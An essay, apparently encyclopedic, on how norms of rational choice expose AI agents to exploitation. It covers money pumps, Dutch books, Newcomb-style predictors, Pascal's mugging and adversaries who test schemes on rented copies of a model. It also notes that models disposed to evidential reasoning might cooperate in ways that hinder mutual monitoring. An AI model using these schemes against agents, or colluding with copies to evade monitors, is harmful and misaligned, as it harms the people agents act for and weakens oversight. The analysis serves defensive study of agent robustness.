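# Rationality Norms as Attack Surfaces for AI Agents

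## What does it mean to attack an agent through its rule of choice?

A norm of rationality is a general rule for forming beliefs or choosing actions, such as "maximise expected utility" or "revise your probabilities by Bayes' rule". Some of the best-known arguments for such norms are based on the risk that an agent that breaks them will accept trades that ruin it. But obeying a norm also carries a risk, because it makes the agent predictable. Someone who knows the norm can sometimes design an offer, threat or message to exploit it, and the same attack may then work on every agent that obeys the norm. AI agents, programs that buy, negotiate and decide on people's behalf, have made this a practical problem because their makers can build or train a rule into an agent and then run the same agent many times.

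A shop's pricing policy is a simple example of the mechanism. Shortly before the 2014 holiday season, Walmart extended its promise to match competitors' prices to online sellers such as Amazon, which let anyone with a registered seller's account list an item at any price. Money (2014) reported that scammers made pages that appeared to offer the PlayStation 4, a $400 games console, for under $100, then took screenshots to Walmart stores and asked cashiers to match the price. An unknown number succeeded, because the rule depended only on evidence that they could supply themselves. Walmart then rewrote the rule to exclude prices from marketplace and third-party sellers.

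Security engineers use the term attack surface for all the points at which an outsider can put something into a system and so affect its behaviour, such as a login form, a network port or a file that the system opens. A rule can also be such a point, and *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) applies the term to one. Its experiments placed AI agents in simulated environments with a mechanism for reporting and penalising violations of local rules of conduct, and agents fine-tuned as bad actors filed false reports to eliminate competitors. An outsider can exploit the norms of decision theory in much the same way, although these govern one agent's own beliefs and choices rather than dealings between agents.

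A norm-level exploit, then, is a scheme that makes every agent obeying a given norm lose, or act as the adversary wants, given stated powers of the adversary. The final condition does a lot of work. Almost any rule fails against an opponent who can do anything, so a claim to have found an exploit means little until someone spells out what the adversary can do. Five powers recur in the literature:

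- The adversary can offer bets or trades, choosing their terms and their order, which the agent may accept or refuse.
- It can make promises about what it will pay or do later, including promises of sums so large that even a slight chance of payment weighs heavily.
- It can choose what the agent learns, by forging evidence or by passing on only some of the truth.
- It can predict the agent, which means forecasting the agent's choice better than chance and acting on the forecast beforehand.
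- It can move first, binding itself to a course of action before the agent has chosen. Many threats work like this.

The console scammers needed only the power over what the shop learned.

Schemes also differ in whether the agent's loss is certain. In a sure loss, the agent ends up poorer whatever happens. A money pump causes a sure loss through a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent, and a Dutch book does so through a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities. In a loss in expectation, the agent loses on average but may win on a given day. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, suggest that a sure loss makes the stronger argument against a decision rule, because rival theories disagree about what "expectation" means. The difference hardly matters to an adversary who can repeat the scheme, as a casino does.

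An adversary steers an agent by getting it to do what the adversary wants, even if the agent is no worse off by its own reckoning. Taken literally, this includes ordinary paid employment. Steering becomes worrying when the adversary offers something it can give with almost no sacrifice, such as a promise it will never have to keep or a true fact picked for its effect, and when the person the agent acts for would have objected.

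### Expected utility and conditioning

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. With invented numbers, suppose passing is worth 100 and failing 0, and studying subtracts 10 from either value but raises the chance of passing from 50% to 80%. Studying then has an expected utility of (0.8 × 90) + (0.2 × −10) = 70. Not studying has (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 0) = 50, so an expected-utility maximiser studies.

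The student in the encyclopedia's example first argues that he shouldn't study, because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He is wrong to treat the result as fixed, because studying changes his chance of passing. The same kind of argument, from "better in every case" to "better", is much harder to dismiss in a setting discussed later.

Conditioning is the matching norm for beliefs. When an agent learns evidence E, it replaces its probability for a hypothesis H with its earlier probability for H given E, which is the probability of H and E together divided by the probability of E. The agent's probabilities before it learns the evidence are called its prior. Suppose a shop thinks that 2% of price-match requests rest on fake listings, and that all of these requests show a price under $100, while 1% of honest requests do. Out of 10,000 requests, 200 fake ones and 98 honest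 ones would show a price under $100. A screenshot with such a price should therefore raise the shop's probability of fraud from 2% to 200/298, or about 67%.

So conditioning would have protected this shop against a crude forger. But a forger who knew the shop's figures would list the console at $320, where honest discounts are common and the same calculation would barely change the shop's estimate. This forger relies on the shop doing the arithmetic correctly, as it does in both cases.

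### Newcomb's problem

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both maximise expected utility, but they use different probabilities to calculate it. A CDT agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, whereas an EDT agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its doing that act. In most decisions, including the student's, the two theories recommend the same act. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard case in which they differ, Newcomb's problem, which he named after the physicist who thought of it, William Newcomb.

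An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or take both. The agent knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it foresaw the agent taking that box alone.

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
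| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the predictor in Newcomb's problem an accuracy of 99%. An EDT agent conditions on its own choice, so it values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000) = $11,000. It therefore takes one. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change what is in the box. If p is its probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p. So it takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000.

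The theories disagree even if the predictor is much less than 99% reliable. Setting the two EDT sums equal gives a break-even accuracy of 50.05%, so with these stakes the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin flip.

Philosophers still dispute who is right. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that an agent who gives up $1,000 has made a mistake whatever the other box contains. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) disputes that the problem forces a rethinking of evidential approaches, and challenges those who think it does to fully describe a case in which a rational agent could come to hold the required probabilities. EDT has its own problem case, the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A simple EDT agent gives up smoking because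 smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, although abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer.

A third kind of agent, the updateless agent, follows the policy that looked best from its prior, even after it learns that a single step of that policy would leave it worse off.

### When a loss counts against a rule

One can easily invent a situation in which a given decision rule does badly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", in which an agent picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards the agents that follow it and punishes all others. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a blunter case, the "mind police", a powerful being that destroys any agent it judges to be using decision theory X. Neither example reveals a fault in the losing rules, because one could construct the same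 kind of example against any rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to distinguish unfair problems, which reward or punish agents for the procedure they use to decide, from fair ones, which respond only to predictions of what agents will do. Newcomb's problem counts as fair on their view because any agent that predictably takes one box gets the million dollars, whatever its reasons.

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, takes an arbitrary decision theory, XDT, and offers an agent a choice of one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it, and nothing if XDT permits taking it. If XDT requires the transparent box, an agent that follows XDT gets $1,000, while an agent with the opposite rule gets $2,000. If XDT requires the opaque box, the follower gets nothing and the agent with the opposite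 rule gets $1,000. If XDT permits either, the opaque box is empty, and an agent that always takes the transparent one does at least as well as the follower. The organiser needs to know only what XDT permits, not which theory the agent follows, so every agent faces the same boxes with the same contents.

One reply is that the agents are not in the same situation, because an agent that knows it follows XDT can infer something about its coming choice that another agent cannot. Skalse thinks this reply may succeed, but notes that it would also disqualify some versions of Newcomb's problem. If the reply fails, every decision theory does worse than some rival in some situation, so being outperformed is weak evidence against any of them.

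Oesterheld and Conitzer propose a stricter standard that is more useful for thinking about adversaries. They look for voluntary loss, in which an agent loses money although it could have walked away losing nothing. Skalse's problem involves no such loss, because the follower of XDT gains either $1,000 or nothing, and the organiser can never profit. Newcomb's problem involves none either. The CDT agent gains $1,000, and since it can foresee that the opaque box will be empty, it would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. When an agent does lose money voluntarily, someone else gains it, which gives people a reason to look for agents with the faulty rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, in which a CDT agent buys a box from a seller who has predicted its choice, meets this standard.

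The test works less well for threats, because a target who walks away from a blackmailer may be harmed for refusing. It is better to compare the target's outcome with how an agent known to refuse would have been treated, but that is harder to establish than the net gain or loss from a bet.

### Bugs, tuned inputs and copies

A software bug is a failure to do what the designer intended. An agent meant to maximise expected utility has a bug if it adds up its probabilities wrongly, and correcting the error makes it follow its norm again. A norm-level exploit works even on an agent whose code is flawless, and the only repair is to change the norm or take away one of the adversary's powers.

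Machine learning research on adversarial attacks has mostly studied inputs designed to make a trained system fail, such as an altered picture that an image classifier mislabels. Attackers usually find these inputs by searching against a particular model, and the same inputs may not work on another. Casper studies weaknesses at a more abstract level, in how an agent reasons about choices. A practical test is whether the attack would still work if the agent followed its norm perfectly. If it wouldn't, the attack was exploiting a lapse in following the norm.

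Real cases can combine a lapse in following a rule with a weakness in the rule itself. FOX6's *WHAT?! Wal-Mart tricked into selling $400 PlayStation 4 consoles for $90* relays a report that some Walmart employees apparently lapsed by never verifying the online prices. But a diligent cashier could have looked up the listing and found an authentic-looking page. Walmart responded by changing the rule.

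An exploit that works on one agent will probably work on its copies. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect AI agents to resemble one another. Agents may share a design or run on the same large language model (LLM), the kind of text-trained system at the core of most current agents. Users also have reason to choose one of the few most capable models. Even models from different companies, trained on overlapping data, make similar errors and are similarly susceptible to adversarial attacks, so an input tuned to one model sometimes works on others.

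An adversary who can rent the same model as its target can test a scheme in private, as often as it likes, and approach the target only once the scheme works. It can also use its copy to predict what the target will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict its behaviour perfectly. Commercial models usually add some randomness to their answers, which makes prediction less accurate but still possible. A firm that runs a thousand copies of one agent also risks losses on many of them at once, because it has no reason to expect most copies to resist an exploit that has worked on one.

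The agent's attitude to its copies may also matter. The AI company Anthropic tests its Claude models on decision theory. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives as a reason that models disposed to EDT might cooperate with each other without interacting directly, which might make it harder to use them to monitor one another.

### The Achilles heel hypothesis

Casper's paper is an early statement of this idea for AI. Its Achilles Heel hypothesis holds that a highly successful goal-directed agent, even a superintelligent one, may still have weaknesses in its decision theory that an adversary can use. An Achilles heel in this sense has four properties: implantability (designers can introduce it, deliberately or not, through design or training), stability (it remains in the system over time), impairment (it causes failures in niche situations), and subtlety (it does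 little or no harm to performance in ordinary situations).

The argument depends mostly on how subtle the difference between CDT and EDT is. The two recommend the same action in almost every case, so an agent could follow either one through years of successful work without meeting a case that exposes the difference. Only an adversary has a reason to create such cases.

Casper also suggests how training might instill either EDT or CDT. In repeated Newcomb problems, an agent that learns only from what actually happened to it would find that taking one box goes with getting rich, and would drift towards EDT. An agent that also compares its winnings with what the other choice would have yielded would find that taking both boxes is better every time, and would drift towards CDT.

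Stability is the least certain of the four properties. Casper concedes that an agent may recognise a flaw in its decision theory and remove it, or build a successor without it. An EDT agent that knew it would face a smoking-lesion problem would rewrite itself to follow CDT beforehand if it could. Casper writes that, by default, most Achilles heels would not survive if a system created its own successors.

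Casper surveys nine candidate weaknesses and shows what would go wrong for an agent that reasons in each way, but he does not show that trained systems reason in any of them. He also says there is no special reason to expect one coherent set of principles to govern a system all the time. He argues instead that a system may act consistently with one theory in a particular domain, which is all an adversary working in that domain needs. Experiments can test whether a given model does this. Kundu and colleagues told nine LLMs how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Six of the models went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, roughly as an EDT agent would. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout, as a CDT agent would. Claude Haiku 4.5's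 cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell to zero as similarity rose further, which fits neither theory.

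## Do money pumps show that obeying the norms keeps an agent safe?

The usual argument for obeying a norm of rationality is that someone can take money from an agent that breaks it. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens its defence of such arguments with the example of an academic choosing a job in 1955. A full professorship pays $5,000, an associate professorship $5,500 and an assistant professorship $6,000. She prefers full professor to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the higher rank would cost her $1,000, which is a lot of money.

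She holds the contract for the full professorship. The dean, who knows her preferences, charges her $20 to exchange it for the assistant post, another $20 to exchange that for the associate post, and another $20 to return the full professorship. She wanted each swap when she made it, but she now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle. Anyone who prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay something to swap, and the dean can charge any fee below that amount.

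### Dutch books

A Dutch book exploits an agent's probabilities in a similar way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Dutch book arguments, an agent assigns a probability of 0.51 to both a statement and its negation. It will therefore pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. A bookmaker sells it both bets for $1.02, and exactly one of them returns $1, so the agent loses 2 cents either way. If the probabilities had added up to less than one, the bookmaker would have bought the bets instead.

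The Dutch book theorem generalises this. Probabilities obey three axioms: none is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Philosophers call an agent coherent if its probabilities obey these axioms. If an agent's betting prices break any of them, some set of bets at those prices guarantees that one side loses.

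The encyclopedia entry *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that an agent with incoherent probabilities could also be guaranteed a profit, if a bookmaker took the opposite side of every bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek has called the resulting argument for incoherence the "Czech Book Argument". This makes it harder to prove that incoherence is irrational, but it gives an agent little protection against an adversary, who will choose the side that makes the agent lose. Researchers can use the same arithmetic to measure how incoherent a language model's stated probabilities are.

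The philosopher David Lewis constructed a two-stage version against agents that plan to update by some rule other than conditioning. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.5 to E and probability 0.6 to a hypothesis H given E. If the agent learned E, conditioning would set its probability for H to 0.6, but the agent has announced a rule that will set it to 0.5. Before anyone knows whether E is true, a bookmaker sells the agent three bets, each at a fair price by the agent's own probabilities.

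| Bet | Price | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| On E and H both being true | $0.30 | $1.00 |
| Against E | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| On E | $0.05 | $0.10 |

The agent has paid 65 cents. If E is false, it collects 60 cents on its bet against E and has lost 5 cents. If E is true, it collects 10 cents on its bet on E. It also now thinks H is only 50% likely, so it will sell the bookmaker a $1 bet on H for 50 cents. If H is true, the agent owes $1 on that sale and receives $1 from its bet on E and H. If H is false, neither bet pays. Either way, the agent has taken in 60 cents and again lost 5 cents. Without the side bet on E, it would have lost 10 cents if E was true and broken even if E was false.

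The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker needs to know how the agent will deviate. If H were going to end up above 0.6, the bookmaker would have to reverse every bet, so a bookmaker who doesn't know which way H will move can't choose which bets to offer. An agent that changes its mind without following a plan is safe from Lewis's scheme. The scheme is therefore an argument against adopting a rival rule in advance, and an announced or programmed rule is the easiest kind to exploit. The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected all arguments that rely on bets placed at different times, a position that *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) disputes.

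### Looking ahead

These schemes assume that the agent judges each trade separately, but it might not. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus and would accept either of two $2 bets but not both. An agent that added up its bets before accepting them would notice that it was paying $1.02 for a guaranteed $1.

Foresight also helps against the dean. Suppose the academic knows all three offers are coming and works backwards from the last one, a method called backward induction. She sees that if she took the associate post, she would then pay to get the full professorship back. Accepting the second offer would therefore return her to her original job with $60 less. She would rather keep the assistant post, so she declines the second offer and pays only $20, for a job she prefers to her original one.

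Gustafsson accepts this and redesigns the scheme. In his Upfront Money Pump, the dean first asks the academic for a fee, say $20, to leave her alone with her full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer her a free swap to the associate post. If she refuses that too, he will offer her a free swap to the assistant post.

She works backwards again. At the last offer she would take the assistant post, because she prefers it to the full professorship. The offer before it is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. So if she refuses to pay now, she will end up as an associate professor, and she would rather be a full professor with $20 less. Her foresight makes her pay, although she could have kept her contract without paying by refusing three times. If small payments never change how she ranks the posts, the dean can add rounds until she pays over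 $1 million at the start.

Gustafsson requires that the victim know the whole scheme in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you do needn't be a sign of irrationality. That condition makes sense in an argument about whether the victim's preferences are at fault. But a real adversary has no reason to respect it, and can use the dean's original scheme on any agent that can't foresee the next offer. An agent with cyclic preferences is vulnerable whether or not it knows the scheme in advance.

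### Sticking to a plan

The academic could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, notes that AI alignment researchers often discuss an informal version called "updatelessness". A resolute agent keeps its contract and its money even if its preferences are cyclic.

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments. He considers it irrational for an agent to follow its plan while preferring, all things considered, to abandon it, since abandoning it would now get the agent something it likes better. The agent might instead revise its preferences to fit the plan, but then it has given up its original preferences, and the money-pump argument was meant to show that it had to. If it binds itself so that it can't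 deviate, it has used an option that the original problem didn't include, and it wouldn't want to use that option if it had to give up enough to do so. Or it might simply care about keeping to its plans. Gustafsson replies that having made a plan gives the agent no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it have lapsed.

Several of these replies depend on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at a given point depends only on what can still happen from there. Defenders of resolute choice deny this principle. The dispute matters less to a designer worried about adversaries than to a philosopher, because the dean gets no fees from a program that reliably refuses to pay for anything it could have kept for free, whether or not the refusal counts as rational. But the program has to recognise the trade that completes the loop, which is easy with three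 contracts and much harder across thousands of different purchases.

### Agents that refuse to rank some options

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. Independence requires that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options leave the preference between them unchanged. Continuity requires, roughly, that sufficiently long odds can offset any outcome, however good or bad.

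Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent will pursue a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in one respect the agent cares about and better in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems these writers cite and found none that proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation, and the Dutch book results constrain beliefs but not preferences. Money-pump arguments would connect failing to maximise expected utility with pursuing dominated strategies, but they are not theorems, and they need assumptions that may be false. Some readers replied that "coherence theorems" had always been just a loose label for results connecting some kind of self-inflicted loss with some kind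 of coherence.

Thornley's main target is completeness. He imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. She might well still have no preference, in which case she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

A dealer could try to exploit the gap by trading her the album for her egg, then offering the egg back for the album plus a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, yet together they leave her worse off. But she doesn't have to make the second swap, and if she stops after the first, the dealer has only traded an album for an egg. Gustafsson agrees that this is an implausible way to exploit someone.

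His Precaution Money Pump is meant to force her to pay. With dollar amounts filled in, it starts with the dealer asking the owner of the egg for $1 to go away. If she refuses, he will ask for $2 to go away. If she refuses again, he will offer to swap the egg for the album for free, and if she refuses that, he will offer the same swap for $1. She might accept this last offer, because she doesn't rank the album minus a dollar below the egg. To avoid this, a cautious person would take the free swap one step earlier. So when the dealer asks for $2, she is effectively choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and she might choose either. She therefore pays $1 at the start rather than risk losing $2.

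Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. He proves that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can see which trades are coming, the policy never requires it to choose against its preferences. An owner who follows the policy will not pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, or pay for the album after refusing it for free. Since she no longer faces those risks, she has no reason to pay at the start.

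Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, which is to follow a plan unless you prefer not to, and grants that his argument would fail if rationality required it. He argues that rationality doesn't require it, because at the last step the refused offer is in the past and can't make one choice better than another. But Thornley is asking how capable artificial agents will behave, and an agent can adopt a policy because it is effective and easy to follow, even if rationality doesn't require it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports Thornley's view, and he seems to be right as far as resisting adversaries is concerned. His policy depends on memory, however, so an agent that forgets what it has refused, or hands the next trade to a copy without that record, could still lose the dollar.

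Petersen turned the idea into a general rule for choosing among plans. The agent may pick any plan that is acceptable to it now, unless that plan was worse than another currently acceptable plan at an earlier stage. He proved that an agent using the rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. He was replying to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that incomplete preferences make agents play strictly dominated strategies.

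Petersen also considers whether an agent following his rule would come to behave as if its preferences were complete after many choices. He compares it to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay. One commenter on Petersen's post objected that the agent still completes its preferences under this proposal, just at the very first step. The question matters to Thornley because his proposal for building AI systems that willingly let people shut them down relies on lasting preferential gaps.

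Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, the full independence axiom and continuity assume completeness, so they are weakened if Thornley is right. His argument against cyclic preferences does not assume it. An agent therefore has good reason to avoid preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but it doesn't have to maximise expected utility to be safe from money pumps.

### What coherence protects against

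Money pumps show that some agents lose by breaking a norm, but not that agents who obey it are safe. For probabilities, the second claim needs a separate result, the converse Dutch book theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. If an agent's betting prices obey the probability axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. Brian Skyrms later proved a similar result for agents that update by conditioning. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extended both the Dutch book theorem and its converse to evidence with a prior probability of zero, where the ordinary formula would divide by zero.

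The restriction to finite sets of bets is necessary. Suppose an agent believes that someone has picked a whole number and that every number is equally likely. It must give each number a probability of zero, so for each number it should be willing to give away a bet that pays $1 if that number was picked. If someone takes all the bets, one must win and the agent is certain to lose $1, though in practice nobody can place infinitely many bets.

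An endless series of trades can also trouble an expected-utility maximiser. In Gustafsson's Infinite Money Pump, a dealer keeps offering the agent more money, and the agent can stop at any point and keep what it has. Each offer looks right to accept by itself, but an agent that accepts every one must return everything and pay a penalty. Gustafsson argues that an agent with foresight would not accept them all, although it passes up a further sure gain wherever it stops.

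A more practical limit is that the converse theorem doesn't protect a coherent agent from a bookmaker who knows the outcome. Suppose the agent gives each of two teams a 50% chance of having won a match that has already finished. Someone who saw the result can buy a $1 bet on the winner from the agent for 50 cents. The theorem still holds, because the agent thinks the other team might have won. It rules out only losses that a bookmaker could guarantee without knowing how the bets will turn out.

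The standard results on conditioning are also limited, because they assume that exactly one of the things an agent might learn is true. As the encyclopedia reports, J. Dmitri Gallow showed that when this assumption fails, a bookmaker can sometimes make a Dutch book against an agent that conditions. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the agent knows that it will learn either that door 1 is empty or that door 3 is empty. If the prize is behind door 2, both facts are true. Whichever one the agent learns, conditioning on that fact alone raises its probability for door 2 from one third to one half. The bookmaker buys a $1 bet on door 2 from the agent for 33 cents beforehand and sells it back for 50 cents afterwards, so the agent loses 17 cents wherever the prize is. The agent could avoid this loss by conditioning on which fact it was told, since it is told only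 one.

Coherence also doesn't protect every agent from a predictor. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller who predicts the buyer's choice profits from a CDT agent with coherent probabilities.

### Agents that can't work everything out

A fully coherent agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. No real agent can do this, because no procedure can tell in general whether a statement is a logical truth. Someone who has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and gives the theorem a probability of 0.9, is incoherent on a strict reading of the axioms. But a bookmaker can be sure of profiting from the mistake only by knowing that the theorem is true. For agents with limited computing power, safety therefore depends on how much computing power their opponents have.

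Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for such agents in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day the agent posts prices for shares in mathematical statements, and a share pays $1 if its statement is true. A separate program gradually works out proofs. Traders, also computer programs, buy and sell shares in response to the prices. The agent satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

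Each statement in a long series might claim that a particular digit of pi is a 7, with the digits so far out that no efficient trader can find a useful pattern in them before they are computed. If the agent kept pricing shares at about 20 cents, a trader could keep selling to it within a fixed budget, and the trader's profits would grow without limit as the digits were computed. An agent that satisfies the criterion must therefore bring its prices towards 10 cents, even though each statement is already provably true or false.

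Garrabrant and colleagues also constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it simulates a growing collection of traders, limits their budgets, and looks for prices at which their combined orders would make almost nothing however the open statements turned out. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The criterion allows a trader with more computing power to exploit the agent without limit. Even an efficient trader can take a large sum from the agent before the agent's prices improve, because the criterion rules out only unlimited profits.

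## What can large promises extract from an expected-utility maximiser?

An agent can have coherent probabilities and maximise expected utility, yet place no limit on how good an outcome can be. Its utilities are then unbounded, so for any prize there is another it values a thousand or a trillion times as much. The simplest examples are agents that value every extra dollar, or every extra life saved, equally, however many came before. Large promises work on such agents because a big enough prize can make up for any improbability, and enlarging a promise takes no extra effort.

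### A ticket worth more than any of its prizes

In the St Petersburg gamble, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, because the prize doubles as its probability halves, so the expected value is infinite. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that the gamble has no fair price for an agent that values money linearly. A version that pays nothing if heads takes more than n flips is worth $n. The full gamble is better than every such version, so the agent prefers it to any finite sum. But every prize is finite, so the gamble always pays less than the agent thought it was worth.

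A seller can exploit this gap. Suppose heads first comes up on the fourth flip and the agent wins $16. The agent prefers a new ticket to $16, so it will give back its winnings, plus a fee, to play again. It would do the same if it had won $1 million. Casper points out that a naive agent would keep doing this forever.

Russell and Isaacs also describe a scheme that works on an agent with foresight. Lin owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger owns another, based on a different coin, and will come to meet her unless she pays $50 to avoid it. At the meeting, he will tell her what her ticket has won, then offer to swap it for his, which is still undecided, if she adds $100. Lin knows that she will accept the swap no matter what she has won. Meeting him would therefore leave her with his ticket minus $100, while paying leaves her with her own ticket minus $50. Before she learns the result, the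 two tickets are equally good, so she pays. She could have kept her ticket and her $50 by going to the meeting and refusing the swap.

These schemes work only if the agent believes that the seller could pay any prize, however large. An agent that knew the seller had only $1 billion would value a ticket at about $31 and keep any prize of $32 or more.

### Infinitely many good bets

In *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), the philosopher Vann McGee constructed a Dutch book against agents with unbounded utilities. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and a bookmaker offers an endless list of bets on when that will happen. The first four are below.

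| Bet | Agent wins | Agent loses | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $1.50 |
| 2 | $9 if it comes on toss 2 | $4 if it comes on toss 1 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $21 if it comes on toss 3 | $10 if it comes on toss 2 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $45 if it comes on toss 4 | $22 if it comes on toss 3 | $0.0625 |

Every bet on the list has a positive expected value, but an agent that takes them all is certain to lose $1. If tails first comes on toss 2, for example, it wins $9 on the second bet and loses $10 on the third. The expected values of the separate bets add up to $2, but the expected value of the whole package is minus $1. The two figures can differ only because the stakes grow without limit.

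Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, reply that Dutch books have no force in infinite cases. They compare the bettor to Eve, whom Satan offers an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Taking any given piece makes her better off, whatever else she takes, but taking every piece is a disaster. If Eve must choose all her pieces at once, they argue, she need not take every piece just because each is worth taking. She can take a million pieces and stop. No choice is best, since a million and one would be better, but many choices are good. McGee's bettor can likewise take the first thousand bets.

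The case is harder when the offers come one at a time. If Eve can't bind herself, and is sure that taking this piece won't affect what she does later, she has reason to take each piece and so ends up expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this conclusion. They say that she is rational throughout and that her inability to bind herself ruins her.

Russell and Isaacs answer that neither part of this reply saves Lin. She has only a few strategies to choose from, and one of them beats the one she follows. The excuse that she can't bind herself would also cover agents that lose money through finitely many trades, so anyone who accepts it must also give up the ordinary arguments for expected utility. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, also rejects the principle that a rule is blameless if the only agents it leads to disaster are those who can't bind themselves.

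Schemes that need infinitely many bets, such as McGee's, are no threat to a working agent. But a single promise of a large, finite prize can be enough to exploit one that maximises expected utility.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. The wallet contains 10 livres, which Pascal values as much as one happy day. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The promise is therefore worth 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over his wallet for an expected gain of 99 happy days.

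The mugger could have asked for far more. If he promises something worth 10³⁰ units and the agent believes him with probability 10⁻²⁰, the promise has an expected value of 10¹⁰ units. An agent that maximises expected utility should give up anything worth less than that in exchange for the promise.

Bostrom's mugger asks how likely Pascal thinks he is to deliver before making the final offer, but he doesn't need the answer. Kosonen notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) that if Pascal gives any non-zero probability to the mugger's being able and willing to deliver any finite amount of utility, the mugger can raise the offer until its expected value is positive. He can also promise far more than necessary, since 10¹⁰⁰ is as easy to promise as 10³⁰. He doesn't need to know what his victim wants either, because he can promise a vast amount of whatever it values most. One message could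 therefore work on every agent that has unbounded utilities and doesn't rule the claim out completely.

Someone making a large promise can ask for more than money. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, a proposal for AI agents posted on the engineering preprint server engrXiv, Razdan points out that a large enough promise can reverse an agent's preference between any two actions. An AI system that strictly maximised expected utility might disclose secrets or cause physical harm in return for a reward that was almost certainly imaginary.

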